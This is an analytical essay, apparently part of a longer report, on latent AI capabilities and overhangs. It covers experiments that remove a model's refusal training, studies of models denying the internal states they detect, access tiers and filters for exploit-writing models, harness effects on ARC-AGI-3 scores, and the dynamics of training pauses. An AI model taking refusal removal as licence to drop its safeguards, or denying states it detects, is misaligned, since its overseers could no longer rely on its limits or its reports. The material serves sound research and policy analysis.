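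The cleanest test would be to train copies of one model with and without refusals, keep everything else the same, and compare them on many harmless tasks. If the copies trained to refuse did worse on all the tasks, that would suggest refusal training weakens something the tasks share. Separate declines in only a few skills would be closer to scopolamine's uneven effects on memory and algebra.

### An ability that refusals held back

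*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that removing refusals made a language model better at telling when someone has altered its internal state, an ability with no obvious connection to harmful requests. The work built on an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named such changes about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

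The researchers first found the pattern of internal activity that represents each of 500 concepts, such as "bread". They added that pattern to the model's activity partway through its calculations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In control trials they added nothing. Without these trials, a model that always said yes would have appeared to detect every injected thought. The main model was Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights.

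The table shows the results for the ordinary model and for a version with its refusals removed, at the same strength of injection.

| | Ordinary model | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injected concept | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detected it and named it correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reported a concept when there was none | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The researchers found similar results in four other models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They suspected that post-training had taught the models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit made them answer "no" even when they had detected a change. In a separate test, they trained models to affirm such states instead, and detection also rose substantially.

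If the model's answers were unrelated to the injections, a greater tendency to say yes could not by itself explain the result, because false reports would have risen as much as correct ones. But the model may have become more likely to report a signal it already had, without getting better at sensing it. Suppose the model has an internal measure of disturbance that follows a bell curve, an injection raises it by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and the model answers "yes" above some threshold. A threshold strict enough to give 10.8% correct detections would produce a false report only about once in 900 control trials, which is too rare to show up in most experiments. Lowering the threshold until false reports reached 7.3% would raise correct detections to about 64%.

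Those figures almost exactly match the table, although this simple model may not describe what happens inside Gemma. The naming results fit the same explanation. The ordinary version of Gemma correctly named 43% of the concepts it detected, and the version without refusals correctly named 38%. The version without refusals named more concepts in total because it reported more of them.

If this is right, the ability was latent in the sense used here, and the refusals mostly suppressed the report, though this may be true of only part of the hidden ability. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues trained a small fixed adjustment to the model that raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of the training, without increasing false reports. Lowering the threshold alone could not do that, so the adjustment probably also made the signal clearer.

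In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap without removing anything. They injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights while it processed the earlier part of a conversation, then asked it about them. By default the model denied noticing anything, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. They brought out this existing ability by giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, which raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

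Post-training seems to have both given Gemma the ability to detect injected thoughts and taught it to deny having that ability. Before post-training, the model reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so it could not tell the difference. Another open model, OLMo, began to distinguish the two cases at the stage where developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Going back to the version from before post-training would therefore remove the ability along with the denial.

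This is an exception to the idea that refusals affect only the subjects they are meant to cover, but it involves a single, unusual ability, measured in fairly small models under artificial conditions. Removing refusals also made Gemma less coherent under stronger injections, so it did not simply make the model better. Nothing in the experiment suggests that Gemma's mathematics or programming improved.

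### Who gains when a filter comes off

When a company removes a filter, its customers can gain abilities overnight even though the model stays the same. In September 2026, the help Anthropic's customers could get with browser exploits depended on their level of access. Requests from Fable 5.1 customers went to Opus 4.8, which had succeeded in 8.8% of attempts on the Firefox test. Anthropic directed verified security professionals to Opus 5, which had succeeded in 52.4%. It planned to soon offer them its most capable model, Mythos 5.1, which had succeeded in 98.0%. That access would give them a much better tool without any change to the model itself.

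Access can also shrink suddenly. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, three days after their release, following a US government export-control directive. What customers could do would have fallen sharply on that date and would rise sharply if access returned, even if the weights did not change.

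The change in access may matter most to someone defending a hospital's computers, because a model that writes exploits is far more dangerous when the public can use it than when only a few vetted partners can. A forecaster would instead compare Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found that the two models had similar cyber abilities. Each took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. On a simulated industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in none.

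Between June and September, Anthropic's unrestricted model improved on the Firefox test, while public requests blocked by the filter still went to Opus 4.8. As a result, the gap between the two models widened from about 80 to 89 points.

Anthropic also relaxed part of the filter during those months. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, which Anthropic considers more useful to defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. Opus 5 was already allowed to search source code, and it found flaws on OSS-Fuzz about as well as Mythos 5.1 did, with success rates of 79.4% for Opus 5 and 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting flaws, achieving the most serious kind of exploit on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic therefore lifted the filter for a task where the public could already get equally good help, and kept it for exploitation, where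 lifting it would have made the most difference.

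## Limits on thinking time, memory and tools

Of all the restrictions people place on AI systems, limits on thinking time, memory and tools come closest to a shared bottleneck, because they affect any task that takes several steps, whether in law, chemistry or programming. Fable 5's classifiers, by contrast, act on only a few subjects.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. If it has to multiply 347 by 286 without writing any steps, it must produce the first digit of 99,242 before working out the results that digit depends on. If it can write first, it can put down the partial products 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082 and then add them. Each step is easy, and the model can read its earlier results.

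Memory matters for the same reason on longer jobs, because a model that loses its notes after every action has to work out the situation again each time. Tools supply what extra time and notes can't, such as today's news or a way to run a program and see whether it works.

Some tasks don't depend on these limits. A model has either learned the capital of Peru or it hasn't, and an hour of thinking will hardly help. In the eight-task example, the shared factor *r* would be close to 1 for simple recall and well below 1 for long calculations.

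### Unhobbling

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length essay called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that artificial general intelligence was close, partly because of what he called "unhobbling", or fixing the obvious ways models are held back by default. He expected three changes to turn chatbots into something like remote workers. Models would take in enough text at once for a company to brief them like new employees, they would spend more computing power thinking about each problem, and they would get full use of a computer.

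This is an overhang argument because it assumes that models already have much of the necessary ability and that fairly easy fixes will release it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the essay's forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Another objection at the time was that models could already take in far more text than before, but this had helped less than expected.

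Developers have since made all three changes in some form. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, takes in up to 500,000 tokens and offers four levels of reasoning effort, according to Hardwareluxx's *Grok 4.7*. Its developer trained it partly on problems that take many hours. But SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) also mentions a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning than Grok 4.6 had. A customer who sees a better score therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from unhobbling.

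The changes also arrived over two years and many releases, which gave people time to notice them. Thinking time, memory and tools can't have been the only things limiting models, because models still fail at many tasks. In SpaceXAI's comparison of four current models, the best one scored 57.9% on a test of long command-line jobs and 19.6% on a test of legal work.

### Chosen limits and missing inventions

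Developers and customers often limit thinking time to save money. In one set of tests, Grok 4.7 used about 81,000 output tokens per task, compared with 36,000 for Grok 4.6. At the list price of $6 per million output tokens, that comes to about 49 cents per task instead of 22. Long reasoning also keeps people waiting, which is a problem in a conversation but less so for an overnight job. SpaceXAI sets Grok 4.7 one level below its maximum effort by default.

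Other limits have different purposes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed their memory caps for safety, and benchmark designers sometimes withhold tools to compare models from different companies on equal terms. People could lift any of these limits just by deciding to.

That was not true of GPT-3's inability to browse the web. Researchers had to give GPT-3 a browser, record people using the browser to answer questions, and train the model on the recordings. Reasoning step by step is a less clear case. The method needed only a few worked examples in the prompt, which anyone could have typed, but researchers had to discover how much it helped. Until then the ability was latent even though nobody was restricting it, much like the overhang Clark described in GPT-4. Once a method is known, leaving it out is a choice, so the limit then fits the definition of a restriction.

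In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such methods, which they call post-training enhancements. They found that the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cite an estimate of around $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, which would make those fractions $500,000 and $5,000. Far more organisations could afford to enhance a leading model than to train one. An enhancement may therefore come from someone the developer has never dealt with, after the developer has finished its safety tests.

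### Compute-equivalent gain

An enhancement that adds ten points on a maths test is hard to compare with one that adds ten points on a general knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues convert both into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without it needs compute *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

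One of their estimates concerns a system in which a model writes many solutions to a maths problem and a second model, called a verifier, picks the best. Researchers originally trained verifiers by checking only the final answers. When they checked each step of the reasoning instead, the system's score rose by about 8 points from 52%. A system with the older kind of verifier and about 200 times as much training compute scored 72%, which is 20 points higher. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point improvement is equivalent to

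200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times the compute.

The same formula can produce absurd results. If 200 times the compute had added only 2 points, the 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times the compute. That figure would mostly reflect how little extra training helped with the test. Davidson and colleagues used this method to calculate a 1.2-million-fold gain on one maths benchmark, and considered some of their estimates implausibly high. Where they could, they used a simpler comparison: if a small model with an enhancement beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small one's.

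### What the enhancements improved

Most enhancements in the survey had a gain of more than 5 on at least one benchmark, and some had a gain of more than 20. The table shows six enhancements that add thinking time, memory or tools.

| Enhancement | Large gain | Smaller gain | Computing cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | None on translation | Unchanged |
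| Retrieval of similar text from a database | 43 on one text-prediction dataset | Almost none on two others | Up to 1.1 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on a set of language tasks | About 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 67 on a letter puzzle | Under 9 on several maths and common-sense tests | Up to 10 times |
| A verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on school maths | Trained only for maths | 200 times |
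| An agent that tests and revises its code | Over 10 on short programs | No fair comparison on most tasks | About 80 times |

The first row shows how uneven the gains were. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use five tools and then beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. One of the tools was a translation system, but Toolformer's translations hardly improved. A tool doesn't help much if the model uses it poorly, or if lacking the tool wasn't what limited the model on that task.

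Step-by-step reasoning was one of the more general enhancements, as would be expected if it removed a shared bottleneck, but it still helped more with maths and logic than with other tasks. It also usually helped larger models more, because a small model that can't do the individual steps gains little from writing them down.

If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold each year (a round number chosen for illustration), a gain of 5 is worth about 1.2 years of that growth and a gain of 20 about 2.2 years. One combination, a web browser plus a method for choosing the best of several answers, had a gain of more than 220 on a test of truthfulness. That is worth almost four years, which is less than the jump in computer chess in 2007. This figure comes from only one test, and Davidson and colleagues doubt the individual figures for combinations. They suspect that enhancements for the same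 task have diminishing returns, in which case multiplying their separate gains would greatly overstate the total.

There are other reasons to treat the numbers as rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a new method tend to choose tests on which it does well. Many of the larger models in the comparisons were also poorly trained for their size, which made them easier to beat. Davidson and colleagues estimated a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning when they used more recent models.

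They could not calculate a gain for some agents. A plain language model can't play Minecraft however much training it gets, so there is no *C′* to divide by. AI Impacts had the same problem with jumps from zero, and it affects the enhancements that extend a model's abilities the most.

The survey covers models from 2023 or earlier. Many models now reason before answering by default, so a prompt that asks for reasoning should add less. Scores on some tests still depend heavily on how much computing power a model may use for reasoning and how much of that reasoning it can access afterwards.

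### One model, two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out each game's rules and goals by experiment. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched to a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. On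 the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

OpenAI stood to gain from this result, since it sells the software with those settings. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran a similar comparison in September on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it selected. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's methods for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. The scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

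| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The harness made a difference of 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

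Memory was evidently the tighter limit. When Astra couldn't keep its reasoning, as in the standard harness, more effort mostly raised the score, perhaps because the model could partly reconstruct what it had lost. When the Provider Adapter preserved its reasoning, more effort made almost no difference. Testing thinking time in only one of these setups would therefore give a misleading idea of how much it matters. As in the eight-task example, the effect of lifting one limit depends on the other. Scores near 100% also have little room to rise, so harder games might show that thinking time matters even with a good memory.

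The drop from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little reasoning is hard to explain, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single score. The gap between the harnesses is much better supported because it appears at all six levels.

Testing costs more under this limit. At maximum effort, the tests cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $17,332 with the Provider Adapter, and the difference was greater at lower effort levels. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that every company's model is tested the same way, and because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

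Astra already partly overcame the handicap by using its own shorthand in the notes it carried forward, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. In the standard harness, Astra scored 54.9 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger difference than changing the harness made to Astra's own score at maximum effort. As TNW points out, widely shared comparisons of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% combined the effects of a better model and a better harness.

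The gain from the Provider Adapter was large and immediate, but it gave customers no new abilities because they were already using the less restricted system. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. The argument's fifth condition therefore failed. The gain was most likely to surprise people who judged the models by the official scores. The comparison covers only one kind of task, although other long tasks that require learning from earlier attempts probably depend on memory in much the same way.

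ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. For each game, Astra wrote its own programs to read the board, predict what would happen and search for a plan. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for guards that moved. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and does not compare them with the scores of people who played without such help. But the harness contained no solutions to the games. Greenblatt and colleagues require that a prompt not supply the ability being tested, and by the same standard the programs count as evidence of what Astra itself can do.

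### Less time to think

Grok 4.7, by contrast, scored 42 at low reasoning effort and 46 at high effort on the Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability. This 4-point difference looks trivial next to Astra's 36 or more, for several reasons.

The effort setting changes much less than the choice of harness did. A model at low effort still reasons, though less, while ARC Prize's standard harness took away most of what Astra had already worked out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

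Averaging also hides part of the effect. The version of the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2* combines ten tests, including office work, scientific programming and difficult exam questions. If the tests had equal weight, and higher effort added 20 points on two of them and nothing on the other eight, the index would rise by 4 points. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, consists entirely of games in which a player has to build on earlier discoveries.

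A point on the index also doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Grok 4.6* shows that the same Grok 4.6 model scored 44 on that version but 61 on an earlier one. It is more useful to compare the effect of effort with the gain between releases. Grok 4.7 scored 2 points more than Grok 4.6 did at high effort, and the two were released about six weeks apart. Turning Grok 4.7's effort down to low lowered its score by 4 points, which is small beside the ARC-AGI-3 result but enough to put it behind the older model.

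Scores on separate tests show unevenness that an average hides. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) gives that model's scores at four effort levels on two older sets of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

| Reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.8% | 27.6% |
| Medium | 87.5% | 61.3% |
| High | 87.0% | 65.1% |
| Extra high | 87.0% | 67.1% |

Going from low to medium effort added 13 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 34 on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set. Going beyond medium added nothing on ARC-AGI-1 and 6 points on ARC-AGI-2. So even within one kind of reasoning, the same limit held back difficult problems far more than easy ones. The puzzles don't show how the limit affects other kinds of ability, such as recalling facts or translating. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, step-by-step reasoning helped less with some common-sense questions than with arithmetic,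 but those results come from much older models.

More thinking didn't help with every puzzle. Grok 4.6 solved one of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at medium effort but failed it at the one lower level and both higher levels, though a single case like this could easily be luck.

### When a limit improves the answer

A more systematic study, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), found that shorter answers can be better. It tested 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. The small models did better on average than the large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%).

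Hakim suspected that the large models made mistakes because they wrote too much. He gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models again, with and without an instruction to use at most 50 words for maths problems and 10 for reading comprehension. With the instruction, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The large models overtook the small ones on the school maths and science questions. Hakim concludes that large models have abilities that ordinary prompts hide.

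If so, these abilities appeared when someone added a limit, the reverse of what the overhang argument describes. But on a reading test that required combining information from several sentences, brevity left the large models very slightly further behind. When Hakim asked for the answer alone, with no reasoning, accuracy fell in both groups. The large models apparently needed to do some reasoning, but did worse on these problems when they did too much.

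The size of the improvement is less convincing, because Hakim chose the 115 problems for which the large models had done poorly. Some of those failures must have been bad luck, and almost any change to the prompt would turn some wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy fell when the models gave answers alone, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation, but a better check would be to reword the prompt without limiting length, or to impose the limit on all 1,485 problems. Marking may also have contributed, since a program had to find the answer in each response and short responses gave it less to misread. Two of the four "large" models also had fewer than 70 billion weights, which is below Hakim's own threshold.

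Even taken at face value, the effect would raise the overall average by only about 2 points, because the gain of 26.3 points applies to just 7.7% of the problems. This assumes that the limit does no harm on the other 92.3%, but it probably would on long calculations, where the model needs space to write out its steps.

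## Caps and pauses on training

A cap on training limits how large a training run may be, and a pause stops developers from training new leading models. Both delay abilities that do not exist yet, so no prompt, tool or change of settings can bring them out. But developers may keep collecting the chips, data and methods needed to produce them. If they could use these resources to train a much stronger model soon after the cap or pause ended, the abilities would count as ones a system "could gain quickly".

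A cap or pause on training is the usual setting for a compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, suggests measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. If the rules allow 10²⁶ calculations in a training run and a developer could manage 10²⁸, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. Some ways of slowing AI create little overhang. A tax on chips, for example, leaves developers with fewer chips to use if the tax is lifted.

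### What developers can store up

During a pause on training, developers can earn money by using their chips to run existing models for customers, then switch the chips to training when the pause ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that such a switch could cause a spike in progress.

Better methods are harder to hold back, because researchers can find them in experiments small enough to fit under a cap. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. In the discussion of *Cruxes for overhang*, a reader suggested that a cap could speed this up by forcing developers to concentrate on efficiency. Stein-Perlman was sceptical. He couldn't see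 why developers would have neglected improvements already within reach, and some improvements only help in large runs.

Training data can accumulate too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, describes a simple pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They would have none left for training, but they might generate training data ahead of time. Under a milder version, a company could have an outside firm generate the data and send it back, so the proposal would forbid buying such data or training on customers' conversations.

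A pause on releases differs from a pause on training because the company keeps training models. The new abilities exist inside the company, and its researchers learn from every run. For everyone outside, the result resembles the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 more than it resembles a compute overhang.

### Catching up or resuming at the old rate

AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens when a developer resumes training after a pause. In the first, the developer immediately catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the second, it continues from where it stopped at its old rate, so a year's pause leaves it permanently a year behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

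One proposed thought experiment helps show whether compute or research matters more. Suppose someone had done a training run as large as GPT-4's in 2018. If the resulting model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a developer with enough chips can catch up. If it would have been much worse, the developer needed the research done in the intervening years, and chips alone can't replace it.

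Developers also learn from large training runs, so a run of 10²⁸ calculations would probably go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. AI progress contributes to further progress, because models help with research, bring in money for chips, attract investors and staff, and produce useful data. A pause interrupts all of this, so developers are less likely to catch up fully afterward.

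AI's help with research has become more important since 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. During a pause, researchers would keep the agents they had but miss the better ones they would otherwise have trained. But frightening new abilities can lead companies or governments to slow down, and a pause would delay that reaction as well.

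### A one-year freeze in numbers

According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, leading developers may be able to increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two. If a government froze the size of the largest training runs for one year while chip supply grew as usual, developers could use at most five times as much compute when the freeze ended as before it began, the amount they would have reached by then anyway.

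The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Full catch-up would therefore add about 15 points at once, or one year of progress. More generally, if a freeze lasts *t* years and developers recover a fraction *c* of the lost progress, the jump is

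15 × *c* × *t* points,

and they remain (1 − *c*) × *t* years behind. If they recover half after one year, they jump by 7.5 points and stay six months behind.

The 15 points come from both better methods and more compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a year of research has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. Combined with an actual fivefold increase in compute, that is equivalent to a 14-fold increase. If every doubling adds the same number of points, compute accounts for about 9 of the 15 and methods for about 6. The table uses this split to show the largest jump under different conditions.

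| During the one-year freeze | Rise during the freeze | Largest jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No new training; chips and methods advance as usual | 0 | 15 |
| No new training; available compute grows threefold instead of fivefold | 0 | 12 |
| No new training; research on methods stops | 0 | 9 |
| No new training; available compute stops growing | 0 | 6 |
| Training allowed up to the old size, using better methods | 6 | 9 |

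Chip supply will probably grow more slowly if the freeze removes a major reason to buy chips. In the last row, unlike in the others, developers can use better methods immediately, so only the unused compute can cause a jump.

Catching up in stages would spread out the jump. Suppose developers are only willing to increase compute by a factor of √5 (about 2.2) from one run to the next, and each run takes three months. Each run then adds half a year's normal progress, so they advance at twice the usual speed. Catching up still takes a full year because the trend keeps rising in the meantime. The index rises by 30 points over that year instead of jumping by 15 in a day. If each run takes six months, they advance at the normal rate and never catch up.

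A freeze would have to last more than five years to produce a jump as large as the one in computer chess in 2007, even if developers caught up fully afterward. Available compute would probably grow less than fivefold per year during a freeze that long. Epoch assumes in its projection that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of computing power adds a year to the time needed to obtain more.

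The fivefold limit on the jump also depends on developers giving training the same share of their chips as they would have without the freeze. They could exceed the limit for a while by moving chips to training from other work.

It is even less certain how much progress comes from compute and how much from methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi concludes from OpenAI's figures that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If he is right, a cap on pretraining alone might have held back very little in those years.

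### How a limit ends

If a limit lasts forever and nobody can evade it, unused chips make no difference. The danger comes from a limit ending suddenly. According to AI Impacts, this could happen if a law expires, courts strike it down, or a government repeals it after a change of opinion or a scare about a foreign rival.

A foreign rival could make a sudden repeal more likely over time. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader stops and methods keep improving at the estimated rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

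A cap set as a fixed amount of compute therefore becomes looser every year, and Carlsmith suggests that the rules could tighten over time to compensate. If the rules stayed the same and a secret project abroad caught up, a government might suddenly lift its own cap. Its companies could then use everything they had stored up, though much of the resulting jump would only match what the rival could already do.

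AI Impacts recommends that when governments set a ceiling on training, they plan from the start for what will follow it. For example, they could raise the ceiling gradually or replace it with safety audits of large training runs.

### Has any technology rebounded?

Nobody has measured a rebound after a compulsory pause in AI, because no such pause has ended. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for rebounds in other technologies. To count as an example, a technology had to grow steadily, pause because of an outside cause, and then grow unusually fast because something it depends on had improved during the pause.

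The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again. Few people spend much money on record-breaking cars, so engineers might have adopted the jet engine earlier in a more valuable technology.

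The pause in the graph for fibre-optic cables had a technical cause. The next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, whereas most earlier transitions had needed only one. The graph looks even more like a rebound, though, because it returns fully to its earlier trend.

Technologies held back by law provide weaker evidence. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but the researcher found no usable data on production costs. In 1974, scientists temporarily banned recombinant DNA experiments, and strict guidelines replaced the ban the next year. Some have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before the ban.

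Nuclear power shows how unusual it is to expect a technology to catch up fully with its old trend once a restriction is lifted. Nuclear construction costs fell during the 1960s, then rose steeply after safety rules tightened. Supporters of nuclear power say lighter rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. If the earlier decline had continued, costs would now be about a millionth of what they are.

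Readers of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed another case, the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleship building between the world wars. In the figures they discussed, the US Navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. After consulting a naval historian's blog, the AI Impacts researcher judged the data unreliable, with some values apparently wrong by a factor of ten. The United States was also at war for most of those years and would have built many ships with or without a treaty.

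One of those readers also pointed out that, regardless of the tonnage figures, aircraft kept improving while the treaty limited ships. So when the US Navy expanded, it built a different kind of fleet, with far more carriers. Developers under a cap on AI might likewise improve whatever the cap leaves out.

The lack of a clear rebound should lower our confidence that one would follow an AI pause, but not by much, because governments rarely ban a technology fully and then lift the ban fully, so there were few chances to observe one. The researcher gives other reasons to expect a weak recovery. Investors and skilled workers may leave a field after a ban, and suppliers have less reason to improve their products when a main customer can't use them. These effects would probably be much weaker after a pause of a few months than after one of ten years.

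### The debate over pausing

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers of a debate about pausing AI could not find anyone to argue for it. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large run anyway. Hardware and methods would also improve during the pause, so companies might resume with a compute overhang. Under the worked example's assumptions, six months of stored progress would amount to at most 7.5 points.

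In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) also opposed longer pauses. She argued that a global pause was unlikely to achieve its supporters' goals, and that even if it could, enforcing it would require worldwide powers that raised the risk of permanent tyranny. Astral Codex Ten also associates her with the worry that a compute overhang would lead to progress too fast for safety researchers to study. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett argued that abilities could jump almost overnight when a pause ended, with a larger jump after a longer pause.

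A critic replying to *AI pause will likely backfire* accepted that removing every limit at once after a temporary pause would make very fast progress more likely. Some supporters of a pause respond that one which ends this way has failed. They say a proper pause would also restrict research on methods and last until there was a consensus that continuing was safe. Such a pause would meet the overhang objection, but it would be harder to enforce and closer to the indefinite pause that Barnett fears.

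Carlsmith includes overhangs among the possible downsides of restraint but thinks that even a limited delay can help, because safety research takes time. He weighs this benefit against the risks people face while they wait. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the annual risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilisation at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks that would be fairly easy to achieve for at least a few years.

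This calculation can include an overhang. If a year of safety research lowers the risk by 3 points and the jump in capabilities after the pause raises it by 1, the pause still passes Carlsmith's test. If the jump raises the risk by 3, the pause has no net effect on it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover make the same comparison in words, saying that an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the later speed-up does more damage than the extra time prevents. But the formula for the one-year freeze shows that pauses gain less time when they cause larger jumps. If developers catch up fully, they reach next year's level on the day they would have reached it anyway. The freeze delays only the levels in between, and people meet them all at once. If developers recover nothing, there is no jump and every later level arrives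 a year late.

Extra time for safety research may also be more useful later. AI Impacts argues that researchers can do more when they can study models close to the dangerous ones. A year-long pause followed by a jump in capability would give them another year with today's models but less time with the models that come next.

### Bringing abilities out early

One way to avoid an overhang is to keep training and releasing models, so that little untapped capability accumulates. Researchers can then study each new level of ability, and governments and the public have time to adapt to it. Developers also gain experience from each training run.

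But releasing models more often may leave less time to prepare, because the releases bring in more money and better models speed up research, so the dangerous level may arrive sooner. Models can also be tested early without being released to everyone. AI Impacts notes that safety researchers can get much of the benefit from access to models the public can't use, and that alarming demonstrations can prepare people for new abilities to some extent.

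A cap on training also limits testing, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. In a November 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had not been obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of pretraining. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more abilities to appear at the next level but doesn't know what they will be, and that he says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

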